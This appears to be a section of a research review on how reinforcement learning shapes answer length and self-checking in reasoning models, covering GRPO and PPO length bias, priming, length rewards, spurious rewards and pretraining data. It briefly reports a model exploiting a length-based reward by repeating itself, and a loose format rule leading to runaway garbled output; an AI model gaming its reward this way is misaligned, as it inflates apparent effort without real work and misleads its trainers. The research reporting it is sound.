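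Suppose a model has already gone wrong and will give the same wrong answer whether it stops at 100 tokens or continues to 1,000. Training acts to lower the probability of both continuations, but because the penalty is divided by the answer's length, it acts ten times as strongly on each token of the short one. The two probabilities have a fixed total, so the long continuation becomes more likely. If every token counted equally regardless of the answer's length, neither continuation would gain on the other when the model chooses between them. By the same logic, once an answer is certain to be correct, dividing by length favours finishing quickly.

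Liu and colleagues propose a corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of by the answer's length, so a token has the same weight in a long answer as in a short one. It also omits the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves. The standard deviation is about 0.24 when one answer in sixteen is correct and 0.5 when half are, so the original formula gives the harder question about twice the weight.

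They tested GRPO and the corrected version, Dr. GRPO, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, using problems from MATH and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At first, answers grew longer and rewards rose under both algorithms. Once rewards were improving only slowly, answers kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO reached similar accuracy on five test sets, and its wrong answers were much shorter. They saw a similar difference with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

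This is stronger evidence about the cause of length than the developers' training curves, because the team compared two algorithms on the same base model and problems. But their correction removes two divisions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Answers also grew under Dr. GRPO, so the comparison doesn't show that all growth is an artefact.

Training with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, can also have a length bias. PPO's mathematical objective does not divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source implementations they examined, including the code for Open-Reasoner-Zero. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where dividing by length only divides by a constant because every piece of text fills a window of the same length.

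### PPO on problems the model never solves

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) analysed PPO's effect on length in more detail in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. R is the actual reward minus the reward predicted by PPO's second network at the last token of an answer. It is positive if the answer did better than predicted and negative if it did worse. PPO spreads R backwards over the answer, multiplying it by a factor λ for each token. λ is often 0.95, so a token ten places before the end receives about 0.6R, while one a hundred places before it receives only about 0.006R.

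If the predictions change little between the other tokens, the credits in a long answer of T tokens add up to about R/(1 − λ), or 20R for λ = 0.95. Dividing by length gives an average of

R / (T(1 − λ))

The loss is the negative of this average credit. For a wrong answer with R = −0.5, it is about 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. The loss is therefore lower for longer wrong answers and for shorter correct ones. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer answers when the model fails and shorter ones when it succeeds. With λ = 1, the average credit no longer depends on T in this way, but prediction errors add up over the answer and can make training unstable.

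The derivation depends on the same division by length that Liu and colleagues found in the PPO code. Without it, the total is about 20R for any long answer. Even with the division, comparing loss values alone doesn't prove that training will move toward longer answers, because the optimiser changes token probabilities in the sampled answers and does not choose the length with the lowest loss.

An experiment by Fatemi and colleagues supports this conclusion. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek-AI had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces and trained it with PPO on four olympiad problems. They chose problems that the model failed to solve even after many attempts, so every answer received a reward of −0.5. The answers still grew longer, and the loss fell. Since none of the answers was correct, the growth cannot have come from long answers succeeding more often. But the experiment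 used only four problems and a model that already wrote long traces, so it is limited evidence about training from a base model.

When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO on four such problems, the same model's answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Because none of the answers were correct, the only training signal left was GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model, which they suggest is smaller for short answers. So failure on every attempt can lead to very long or very short answers, depending on the algorithm.

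Fatemi and colleagues also object to Liu and colleagues' explanation of the GRPO bias, because a longer answer adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor. This is true of an answer's total weight, which no longer depends on length after the division. But the model chooses one token at a time, so when it could continue toward either a short or a long wrong answer, the smaller per-token penalty on the long one still matters. The two teams agree that training on wrong answers favors longer responses and training on correct answers favors shorter ones. Fatemi and colleagues note that training on a wrong answer makes all its tokens less likely, including the one that ends it, while training on a correct answer makes the ending more likely.

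On problems that a model sometimes solves, they expect answers to become shorter. They trained the fine-tuned model on three sets of four AIME problems, which it initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time on average. In all three sets, with both PPO and GRPO, accuracy rose while answers got shorter. This doesn't contradict the invented example above, because a model that has learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces already gives many long answers. Reinforcement learning can then make the shorter correct ones more frequent.

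After PPO training on only eight MATH problems, average response length on 500 other MATH problems fell from 4,842 to 1,965 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 3,718 to 2,041 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose on a broad science test but fell on MATH, from 84.2% to 81.0% for the smaller model and from 92.9% to 90.3% for the larger one, and it fell slightly on two other mathematics tests. Fatemi and colleagues nevertheless describe accuracy overall as steady or improved. Much of the removed text was evidently not needed for the answers, but some of it may have been.

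### Length limits, format rules and the choice of algorithm

The developers' settings also affect length. Tang and colleagues raised the length limit in stages in their main Ring-Zero run, and they tested several settings separately on their smaller base model, which has 104 billion parameters. One test compared training with length limits of about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The higher limit made answers nearly twice as long on average but raised the reward only slightly. If it had mainly allowed more long attempts to finish, the reward would probably have risen more.

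The team also tracked easy questions that the model already answered correctly on its first attempt. Its answers to these kept getting longer as training continued, which the team calls "length inertia". They explain it as a shortcut that lets the model accumulate more reward by writing more tokens. This is not quite right, because a correct answer earns the same reward at any length. In a loss that sums over tokens, a longer answer instead counts for more in the update. But when all the answers to an easy question are correct, their advantages are zero, so the question provides no push toward length. The model probably learned to write more on harder questions and carried the habit over to easy ones through the shared parameters.

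The format rule had a larger effect. The team gave an extra reward for answers with the right structure and compared two definitions of it. The looser one only required the reasoning to be between a pair of tags. Under this rule, length rose rapidly while the reward stayed flat, and the researchers found endless garbled text after the final answer. Someone who saw only the length curve might have thought the model was learning to reason at length. The stricter rule required a second pair of tags around the answer and an immediate stop afterwards, which prevented the runaway growth.

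The team also compared four algorithms on the same base model and data. DAPO and CISPO, two variants of GRPO, strengthen the learning signal from tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Reward and length grew faster with both than with GRPO, and fastest with CISPO, but both were less stable. GSPO, which normalises the loss over each whole answer, produced little growth in length. The same base model can therefore appear more or less prone to long reasoning depending on the algorithm.

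Tang and colleagues' comparison of summed and averaged losses, described earlier, fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' results. In Tang and colleagues' runs, answers grew only when the loss was not divided by length, whereas Liu and colleagues got longer answers with the division than without it.

The two findings may be compatible, because the division weakens both the penalty for long wrong answers and the credit for long correct ones. Removing it restores both in full, which can shorten a model's answers if the long ones are mostly rambling failures, or make long answers more common if they are rare but correct. The second case fits Tang and colleagues' description of a base model that rarely wrote out its reasoning. But the teams also used different models, problems and limits, and Tang and colleagues don't report separate lengths for correct and wrong answers, which would help test this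 explanation.

### What a length curve can establish

A rising length curve shows that a model writes more tokens per answer, on average, for the problems and settings tested. It doesn't show whether each style of answer got longer or the model just used longer styles more often, and the extra text could be useful calculation, repetition or garbage after the answer. Adding an accuracy curve doesn't resolve these questions, because the answers can improve while the loss formula or the length limit makes them longer.

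Liu and colleagues measured the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its base model on 500 MATH problems. Excluding answers cut off by the test's length limit, both kinds were about eight times as long after training. The GRPO bias alone should lengthen wrong answers and shorten correct ones, so it is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But the trained model also solved harder problems, which tend to need longer solutions, so its correct answers came from a different mix of questions. Comparing answers to the same questions would remove this problem.

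Wrong answers are longer on average, but this does not show that length hurts accuracy. In Fatemi and colleagues' tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 3,518 tokens in correct answers on MATH problems and 11,519 in wrong ones. Hard problems tend to produce both long attempts and failures, so this gap would appear even if every extra token helped. To measure the effect of length, researchers have to change it while keeping the problem and the model the same.

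## Training experiments that vary the model, the data or the reward

Developers of large reasoning models changed several things at once, so we can't tell from their training runs which change made a model check its work. Other researchers have trained smaller models many times and varied one factor, such as the base model, the text it learns from before reinforcement learning, or the reward rule.

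### The same training for two base models

Gandhi and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, both base models with about 3 billion parameters. They trained each model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. Training used PPO for 250 steps, with four answers per puzzle and at most 1,024 tokens per answer. A correct answer received a reward of 1, and the right format received a bonus of 0.1. Both models started with similarly low accuracy, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

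One of the puzzles gives the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32. An invented trace with a backtrack could run like this:

> 30 + 25 = 55. Then 55 − 3 × 4 = 43, which is too high, and 55 − 3 − 4 = 48 is worse. Adding the two big numbers leaves too much to take away. I'll go back and subtract them instead, which gives 30 − 25 = 5. Then 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32.

The comparisons with 32 are verifications, and "Go back" is the backtrack. A model that never goes back has to pick a good first operation, because every later step builds on 55. Qwen verified and backtracked more as its accuracy rose, while Llama rarely did either throughout the run.

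The reinforcement learning was the same for both models, so the difference must come from the models themselves. But Alibaba and Meta pretrained their models differently in many ways. Qwen might simply be better at arithmetic, with the checking as a side effect. To test whether the behaviours mattered, the researchers had to add them to Llama.

### Priming with right and wrong answers

They did this by fine-tuning the models on example traces before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote five sets of 1,000 traces, under instructions to use only certain behaviours in each set. One set contained only backtracking, three combined backtracking with either verification, subgoal setting or backward chaining, and the fifth contained all four behaviours. After priming, Llama improved substantially under the same reinforcement learning and matched or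 overtook the unprimed Qwen.

In the models primed with examples of all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more frequent, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. Since the reward depended on the answer and its format, this is good evidence that training can favour some behaviours over others without rewarding them directly. Usefulness alone doesn't explain the difference, because subgoal setting and backward chaining both persisted when the examples paired them only with backtracking.

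In another version of the experiment, the researchers primed Llama only with traces that showed all four behaviours but ended in a wrong answer. In such a trace for the puzzle above, the model might backtrack, try (30 − 25) × 4 + 3 and give 23 as its answer. After reinforcement learning, Llama performed as well as it did when primed with correct traces.

Correct examples can help by demonstrating habits such as checking and by showing what a solution looks like. The wrong-answer arm keeps the habits but removes the solutions, so its result suggests that Llama needed the habits rather than the solutions. The wrong traces still contained plenty of useful material, presumably including valid arithmetic and sensible attempts to combine the numbers. The reinforcement learning that followed still rewarded correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn from wrong answers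 alone.

One control set contained no reasoning, and the other contained as many placeholder tokens as the traces with all four behaviours. Llama stayed at about 30–35% after priming with either, so extra tokens alone are not enough. But the placeholders removed the calculations as well as the checks, so these controls don't compare self-checking with ordinary step-by-step work. All five behaviour sets included backtracking, so they don't show whether verification alone would have been enough.

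Gandhi and colleagues came closer to that comparison in a further experiment. They sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, by whether they contained the four behaviours. They then used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both groups as questions, thoughts and answers, with 8.3 million tokens in each set. They trained Llama on one set or the other, and then on Countdown. Llama performed about as well as Qwen after training on the behaviour-rich text, but improved little after training on the control text.

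This is the better control because both sets contained mathematics in the same format. The rewriting weakens it somewhat, because the researchers asked for the behaviours in only one set, so the behaviour-rich text was partly written by a larger Qwen model. Still, the experiments together are strong evidence that the gain from reinforcement learning depends on what the model does beforehand, at least for a model of this size on this game.

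### Longer examples before reinforcement learning

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on either long or short correct solutions to MATH problems. The long solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that already wrote long traces with reflection, and the short ones from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a conventional model. Accuracy on 500 MATH test problems levelled off below 55% with short solutions, but with long ones it passed 70% and was still rising at 3.5 billion training tokens.

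Reinforcement learning then added more than 3 percentage points for the models fine-tuned on long traces and almost nothing for those fine-tuned on short ones. The style of the traces is a likely reason, but the two sets also came from different teacher models, and the mathematics in QwQ's traces may have been better.

Yeo and colleagues also compared traces that QwQ wrote on its own with traces that they assembled from prescribed steps, including a reflection step written by one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Reinforcement learning raised MATH accuracy from 54.1% to 59.4% when it started from the QwQ traces, and from 48.2% to 52.4% when it started from the assembled ones. They conclude that only the first kind allows significant further improvement. This fits the MATH results less well than their results on TheoremQA, a test of university-level theorems, where accuracy rose from 21.8% to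 25.2% with QwQ traces and stayed at 21.0% with assembled ones. The MATH gains of 5.3 and 4.2 points are not very different.

Training on examples first can also make reinforcement learning less effective. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a base model on conventional worked solutions quickly raised its accuracy, but lowered the accuracy it reached after reinforcement learning and made advanced reasoning behaviours less likely to appear. This is consistent with the weak gains that Yeo and colleagues saw after training on short examples.

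Training a model to copy backtracking and verification does not guarantee better answers. In *QwenLong-L1* (2025), a study of reasoning over long inputs, fine-tuning made both behaviours much more frequent but did not improve final performance. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, the relevant comparison is also accuracy after reinforcement learning, when the reward had selected among the primed behaviours.

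### Rewards for length

Yeo and colleagues also varied the reward. They first trained two models, already fine-tuned on QwQ traces, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The models' traces grew until many exceeded the 16,000-token window, and accuracy fell because those answers never finished. They then tried a reward that changes with length along part of a cosine curve. Correct answers earn more when they are shorter, while wrong answers lose more when they are shorter. An answer that fills the window gets a separate penalty. This reward stabilized length and accuracy during training and improved test results.

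The curve encourages the model to be brief when it is right and to keep trying when it is wrong. When the team instead gave longer correct answers a higher reward, length grew explosively. Length also grew when they lowered the reward for correct answers relative to the reward for wrong ones. They interpret this to mean that the model then needs more confidence before it is worth stopping to answer.

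With enough training, the model learned to exploit even the better-designed reward. It lengthened its traces on hard questions by repeating itself, and it less often used "alternatively", the team's rough marker for trying another approach. Rewarding length can therefore produce longer traces with less exploration. Penalizing repeated phrases shortened the traces and improved test results.

More exploration doesn't always improve accuracy either. PPO has a discount factor, which controls how much of the final reward reaches tokens early in the answer. When the team lowered it for the correctness reward, the model switched approaches more often, quickly abandoned any that didn't lead straight to an answer, and became less accurate. The researchers suspect that the early steps of a long solution got too little credit.

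Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, rewarded extra reasoning more directly. Their method, RLSP, adds an exploration reward that does not depend on whether the answer is correct. In its simplest form, this reward is higher when the model writes more intermediate steps. They applied RLSP to Llama and Qwen models already trained to follow instructions, so these are not zero-RL experiments. With the extra reward and no fine-tuning on examples, all the models they tested came to backtrack, verify and consider alternatives in both mathematics and programming. With a reward for correctness alone, these behaviours appeared only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and only in mathematics.

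Two of their sample traces show different results of rewarding steps. In a geometry problem about a rectangle, Llama-3.1-8B derives a side of length zero at step 28, flags this as impossible and goes back to step 20 to find the mistake. It reaches the correct answer, 141, at step 59. The other problem is to find the probability that a three-digit number ending in 0 is divisible by 4. The model reaches the correct answer, 1/2, at step 7 and spends the next 16 steps confirming it. Llama trained only for correctness answers 2/9 on the same problem, so the extra reward may have helped, but most of the extra steps did not change the answer.

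Ye and colleagues call these behaviours emergent because the models don't show them in an ordinary chain of thought, and they note that pretraining data already contains examples of them. This is a weaker claim than DeepSeek-AI's. The reward isn't specifically for checking, but checking a finished solution is one of the easiest ways to add a step. The experiment shows that a small incentive to keep writing can bring out self-checking in models where a correctness reward did not, but it is poor evidence about what the correctness reward does alone.

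The effect on accuracy is also hard to judge. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct improved from 13.3% to 23.3% on AIME 2024, or three more problems out of 30, and from 81.6% to 83.2% on 500 MATH problems.

### One recipe for ten base models

Zeng and colleagues applied GRPO to ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and they used no length reward or example traces. They kept the settings the same for all ten models, except that they matched the difficulty of the problems to the model and gave the weaker models simpler prompts. Each model trained on about 8,000 problems from MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

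Zeng and colleagues then used GPT-4o, a larger commercial model than the judge in Gandhi and colleagues' study, to identify four behaviours in the answers to olympiad problems: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and enumeration (trying possible cases one by one). They used a model as the judge instead of a word list because they found that keywords correlate only weakly with real reflection. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests and the main change in behaviour for eight of the ten models.

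| Base model | Accuracy before and after | Behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3% → 18.6% | Rare throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 22.0% | Verification and enumeration rose about three- to fourfold from a low level |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | Verification and enumeration rose about three- to fourfold from a low level |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | Verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% to about 50% |
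| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 12.1% → 20.9% | Mostly more subgoal setting |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 18.5% → 36.1% | Mostly more subgoal setting |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | Common from the start, with little change |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.9% → 61.9% | Common from the start, with little change |

Mistral-Small-24B is the clearest case of reinforcement learning making self-checking common. The comparison is between the same model before and after training, and the training neither explicitly rewarded checks nor included examples of them. In a sample trace, the trained model substitutes its first solution into the original expression, finds that it fails, and tries another, which is correct.

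Longer answers alone can't explain such a large rise. If 1% of answers had contained a check and the rate of checks per token had stayed constant, making answers ten times as long would have raised the share to only about 10%. A base model that scores almost zero may still check its work occasionally, so the result doesn't prove that training created the behaviour from nothing.

Length explains the other increases much better. DeepSeek-Math-7B's answers grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200, and its verification and enumeration grew by roughly the same factor, so its rate of checking per token may have barely changed.

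In several models, longer answers did not come with more checking. Answers from Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B grew longer and more accurate without becoming more likely to contain the four behaviours. Many of Mistral-7B's answers ran to the length limit in incoherent, mixed-language text. Its accuracy on GSM8K still rose from 21.2% to 75.0%, one of the largest gains in the study, although its answers contained hardly any visible checking.

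Similarly, when Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B directly from the base model, its accuracy on MATH rose from 52.0% to 77.4% without a noticeable increase in words such as "recheck" and "alternatively". Its answers became shorter and then longer, but never exceeded their original length. As they lengthened, the model also moved back toward the base model, so the penalty for drifting from it may have caused the lengthening. The run had a limit of 4,096 tokens, which left little room for long attempts.

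Reinforcement learning can therefore greatly raise accuracy without making self-checking more common. The Mistral-Small-24B result also limits Gandhi and colleagues' conclusion, because that model needed no priming even though the behaviours were nearly absent. The difference might be due to the model's larger size, different problems or the occasional check in its early answers.

### Random and wrong rewards

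All these experiments assume that a reward for correct answers works because it identifies correct answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by replacing it with rewards that carry little or no such information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on 500 MATH problems, with GRPO:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH after 300 steps |
|---|---|
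| A correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

The base model often gave these wrong answers, and Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to the right answer, so matching them still required mostly sound reasoning. That explanation doesn't apply to rewards assigned by coin toss. The same spurious rewards almost never helped Llama and OLMo2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and some of those models got worse.

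Much of the gain came from Qwen2.5-Math writing Python code in its reasoning more often. The base model already did this in 65% of its answers, making up the output because it could not run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code and 28.0% on answers without (one table in the paper gives 35.0%, but only the lower figure fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%). Under the spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 90% or more. Simply making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, about half the gain from correct rewards.

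Random rewards can strengthen a habit because clipping in GRPO favours tokens the model was already likely to write. Clipping stops counting changes once a token's probability has moved too far. Suppose the bounds are 20% either way and a token has a probability of 0.9. Its probability can rise by at most 11%, so every upward push counts, but downward pushes stop counting once it falls below 0.72. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so the token's probability rises on balance. A token with a probability of 0.1 can hit both bounds, at 0.12 and 0.08, so it has no such advantage.

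When the researchers removed the clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer produced the same rise in code use and accuracy over 650 steps. However, repeated runs without clipping varied a lot, and accuracy sometimes rose or fell by chance, so the experiment supports the explanation but doesn't settle it.

Correct rewards did more than strengthen the coding habit. With these rewards, the share of code rose at first, then fell as the model became better at solving problems in ordinary language. The model still improved when the researchers withheld the reward from any answer containing Python.

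Researchers then disputed whether Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this kind of training to such contamination. Shao and colleagues' own figures give this some support. On AIME 2024, format, wrong-answer and random rewards raised accuracy by about 10 points, compared with 15.3 for correct-answer rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewards not based on correct or majority answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct-answer rewards did clearly better.

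*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and claims that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. In its tests, a question counts as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because a model that switches to a better method will also start to solve questions it used to get wrong. Shao and colleagues found, for instance, that 58.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain came from questions on which it switched from ordinary language to code.

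*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against contamination by noting that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. The test questions could still have leaked into that data, though, in which case a gain measured on them could come partly from memory.

Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation either, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar questions. But when they retold the same problem as a different story, the model stopped writing code. It seems to have learned how to handle familiar kinds of questions. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, they write that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without genuinely improving capability.

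The behaviour in these experiments was writing code, not checking or backtracking, so they don't show that random rewards produce self-correction. But they do show that Qwen is a poor choice as the only test model. A researcher who sees Qwen2.5-Math improve under a new reward needs to compare it with a random reward, or test the new reward on a model from another family, before crediting the reward for the improvement.

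### Controlling the pretraining data

Outsiders can only guess what data models like Qwen and Llama were pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining tiny models (100 million parameters) from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of animals in several zoos, and its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it. A program checked every step as well as the final answer, so a correct answer reached through wrong steps didn't count.

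In the first experiment, the researchers pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained it with GRPO on 200,000 samples from one range of difficulty and measured single-attempt accuracy and pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 answers is correct. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, only single-attempt accuracy improved. On longer problems, pass@128 also improved, by up to 42%, when the GRPO samples had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve. After this training, the model also solved more problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed.

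Training on problems far too hard for the model did not bring these gains, probably because GRPO gets no learning signal from a question if every sampled answer is wrong. Zeng and colleagues likewise report that zero-RL fails when the problems are too hard for the base model.

The second experiment varied how much the model had seen of a setting before reinforcement learning. Pretraining included problems of every length in one setting, such as zoos, but only the simplest two-operation problems in another, such as schools. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve longer problems there. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve even problems with 20 operations. If these shares refer to tokens, 1% is still about 100 million tokens.

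These results support both sides of the argument over whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or amplifies existing ones. After reinforcement learning, the models solved longer problems than any in their pretraining, so the training did more than make familiar solutions more frequent. But the models solved these problems by combining operations they already knew, and the training failed in a setting where they lacked the basic operations.

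The researchers also divided a fixed computing budget between reinforcement learning and mid-training, which here meant ordinary next-token prediction on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Using most of the budget for mid-training and a little for reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems of that length. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, a larger share of reinforcement learning worked better, but a combination still beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Some of what outsiders credit to reinforcement learning may therefore come from developers' mid-training.

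The study measured solved problems and correct steps, but not verification or backtracking. The same pattern might hold for self-checking if it is also a combination of simpler skills, such as comparing two numbers and restarting a calculation, but nobody has tested this with similar control over the pretraining data.

### Larger models and other subjects

Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and failures in small models may not carry over to larger ones. Llama-3.2-3B hardly checked its work on Countdown, while Llama-3.1-8B began to verify more often in Zeng and colleagues' runs. Yeo and colleagues suspect that their 7-billion-parameter model was too small to develop reflection quickly, but they lacked the processors to train a 32-billion-parameter one.

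The task also affects which behaviours develop. Countdown suits checking and backtracking unusually well, because a model can check an attempt by comparing its result with the target, and there are many wrong combinations to back out of. Gandhi and colleagues expect the most useful behaviours to differ in programming, games or creative writing. Ye and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with a correctness reward, developed search behaviour in mathematics but not in programming. Checking a program by reading it is much harder than comparing two numbers, and a check that often misses the error does little to increase the reward.

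## What models already did before reinforcement learning

The controlled runs suggest that the results of reinforcement learning depend heavily on the base model. Researchers can give a base model problems before this training and look for reflection in its answers. They can also test earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training, to see when reflection appears.

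### Reflective phrases in base models

For a 2025 blog post on their Oat-Zero project, Liu, Chen and colleagues tested base models from five families (Qwen-2.5, Qwen-2.5-Math, DeepSeek-Math, Rho-Math and Llama 3) for self-reflection. They gave the models 500 MATH problems and sampled eight answers to each. Every family except Llama 3 produced phrases that suggested self-reflection. The Llama 3 result fits Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, in which an unprimed Llama model rarely checked its work even after reinforcement learning.

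The phrases differed between models, which the team attributes to differences in pretraining text. People verified the list of phrases and left out "wait" because a base model may write it without re-examining anything.

In their later paper on GRPO's length bias, Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They gave it 500 MATH problems with DeepSeek-AI's prompt and used both a word list and a language-model judge to find reflections in its responses. The base model produced a fair number, though fewer than DeepSeek-R1-Zero did on the same problems.

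In one published answer, about the number of entries in the first n rows of Pascal's triangle, the model writes "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It then gives (n + 1)!/[2!(n − 1)!], which equals n(n + 1)/2 and is correct. In another answer, the model writes "Aha!" at a new idea and applies a trigonometric identity, but the printed lines around it don't re-examine anything. The examples show that the base model could interrupt itself and start again, but not how often it did so usefully.

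The prompt also affects how a base model responds. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics tests. It averaged 38.2% when given only the question and 26.5% with the format used for Qwen's chat models, and it scored almost zero with DeepSeek-AI's prompt. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained the model on questions joined to their answers, which would make it resemble a fine-tuned model already. Of the models they tested, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer a bare question rather than continue the text, so it is a better example of a pure base model.

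### Correcting planted errors during pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tracked reflection through pretraining by testing 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers took worked solutions to problems in mathematics, logic, programming and general knowledge, altered them to lead to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue.

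An invented prompt of this kind would be:

> Tom has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 6. 3 × 12 = 38, and 38 − 6 = 32. The answer is 32. Wait,

Essential AI counts every correct answer after a misleading solution as some form of reflection. If the model continues "3 × 12 is 36, so the answer is 30", it has reflected explicitly. If it just writes "The answer is 30", Essential AI calls this implicit reflection. This definition is generous, since the model may have ignored the misleading solution and solved the problem from the beginning.

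The researchers paired each of the 40 checkpoints with each of six datasets. In 231 of the 240 pairs, the model recovered from a planted error at least once. When they used the model's own wrong answers instead, it recovered at least once in 154 pairs. (This is 64.2% of the pairs, though the paper at one point calls it 64.2% of task attempts.) A single success is an easy threshold to meet, since one of the datasets has 8,223 altered solutions.

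Accuracy after planted errors rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.84 on the six datasets. For the models' own errors, the rate of explicit reflection also rose fairly consistently (correlations of 0.49 to 0.88), but accuracy rose less reliably (0.09 to 0.69). The models therefore improved more consistently at acknowledging their own errors than at fixing them. The questions about the models' own errors were hard by design, because the researchers kept only those that every checkpoint of the same size had answered wrongly.

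Some of the behaviour appeared very early in pretraining. One 7-billion-parameter model was tested after 198 billion tokens, about a twentieth of the 4 trillion it was eventually trained on. When given the word "Wait," it continued with "we forgot the cow!" and changed its answer to 8.

To find out how much the supplied word contributed, Essential AI compared three endings to the altered solutions for one set of grade-school problems: nothing, "Wait," and "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with "Wait," closely followed the formula

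accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b

where r is the share of answers with explicit reflection, a is the accuracy when the text admits a mistake, and b is the implicit-reflection accuracy with no added ending. In an invented case with r = 0.4, a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the accuracy is 0.36. The good fit suggests that "Wait," helps by sometimes leading the model to look for a mistake, and r grew with pretraining. Accuracy also improved without any added word, but mostly without the model mentioning an error.

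The experiment shows that partly trained models can reflect when cued, but not that they reflect unprompted. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, found that the finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model writes "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. A model can therefore have some ability to correct errors when cued but rarely write the cue itself.

### Reasoning written by other models

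A base model may have learned to reflect by imitating another model's reasoning. DeepSeek-V3-Base is unlikely to have learned this from published traces of reasoning models, because its pretraining data ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1. The OpenAI-written answers in that data presumably came from conventional models, though such answers can also contain self-correction, as can human discussions. Essential AI's researchers were surprised by how much explicit reflection they found in models trained on ordinary web text.

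The problem is larger for newer models because some developers deliberately include reasoning traces in training before reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues report that MiMo-7B-Base and SmolLM3-3B-Base, whose training mixtures include reasoning data, already write "wait" more than four times per 1,000 tokens. The four Qwen3.5 base models they tested write it 0.93 to 1.96 times. If a model already writes "wait" before zero-RL, its use of the word afterward is weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning can produce it on its own.

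Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid this contamination. The company pretrained a base model with about a trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. It used no synthetic text from language models and tried to remove model-written text from the data it collected. It says reinforcement learning then started with "no prior exposure to reasoning traces".

Microsoft AI compares answers from weaker and stronger checkpoints of this training. In a problem about placing chips on a grid, a weak checkpoint wrongly counts the empty grid as valid and answers 1,024. A strong checkpoint finds that the empty grid contradicts a general claim it made earlier, writes "Wait, let's re-examine" and tests its argument on a single-cell grid. Microsoft AI credits the correct final answer to this check. On programming tasks, a weak checkpoint reviews its changes only in prose, while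 a strong one runs the tests.

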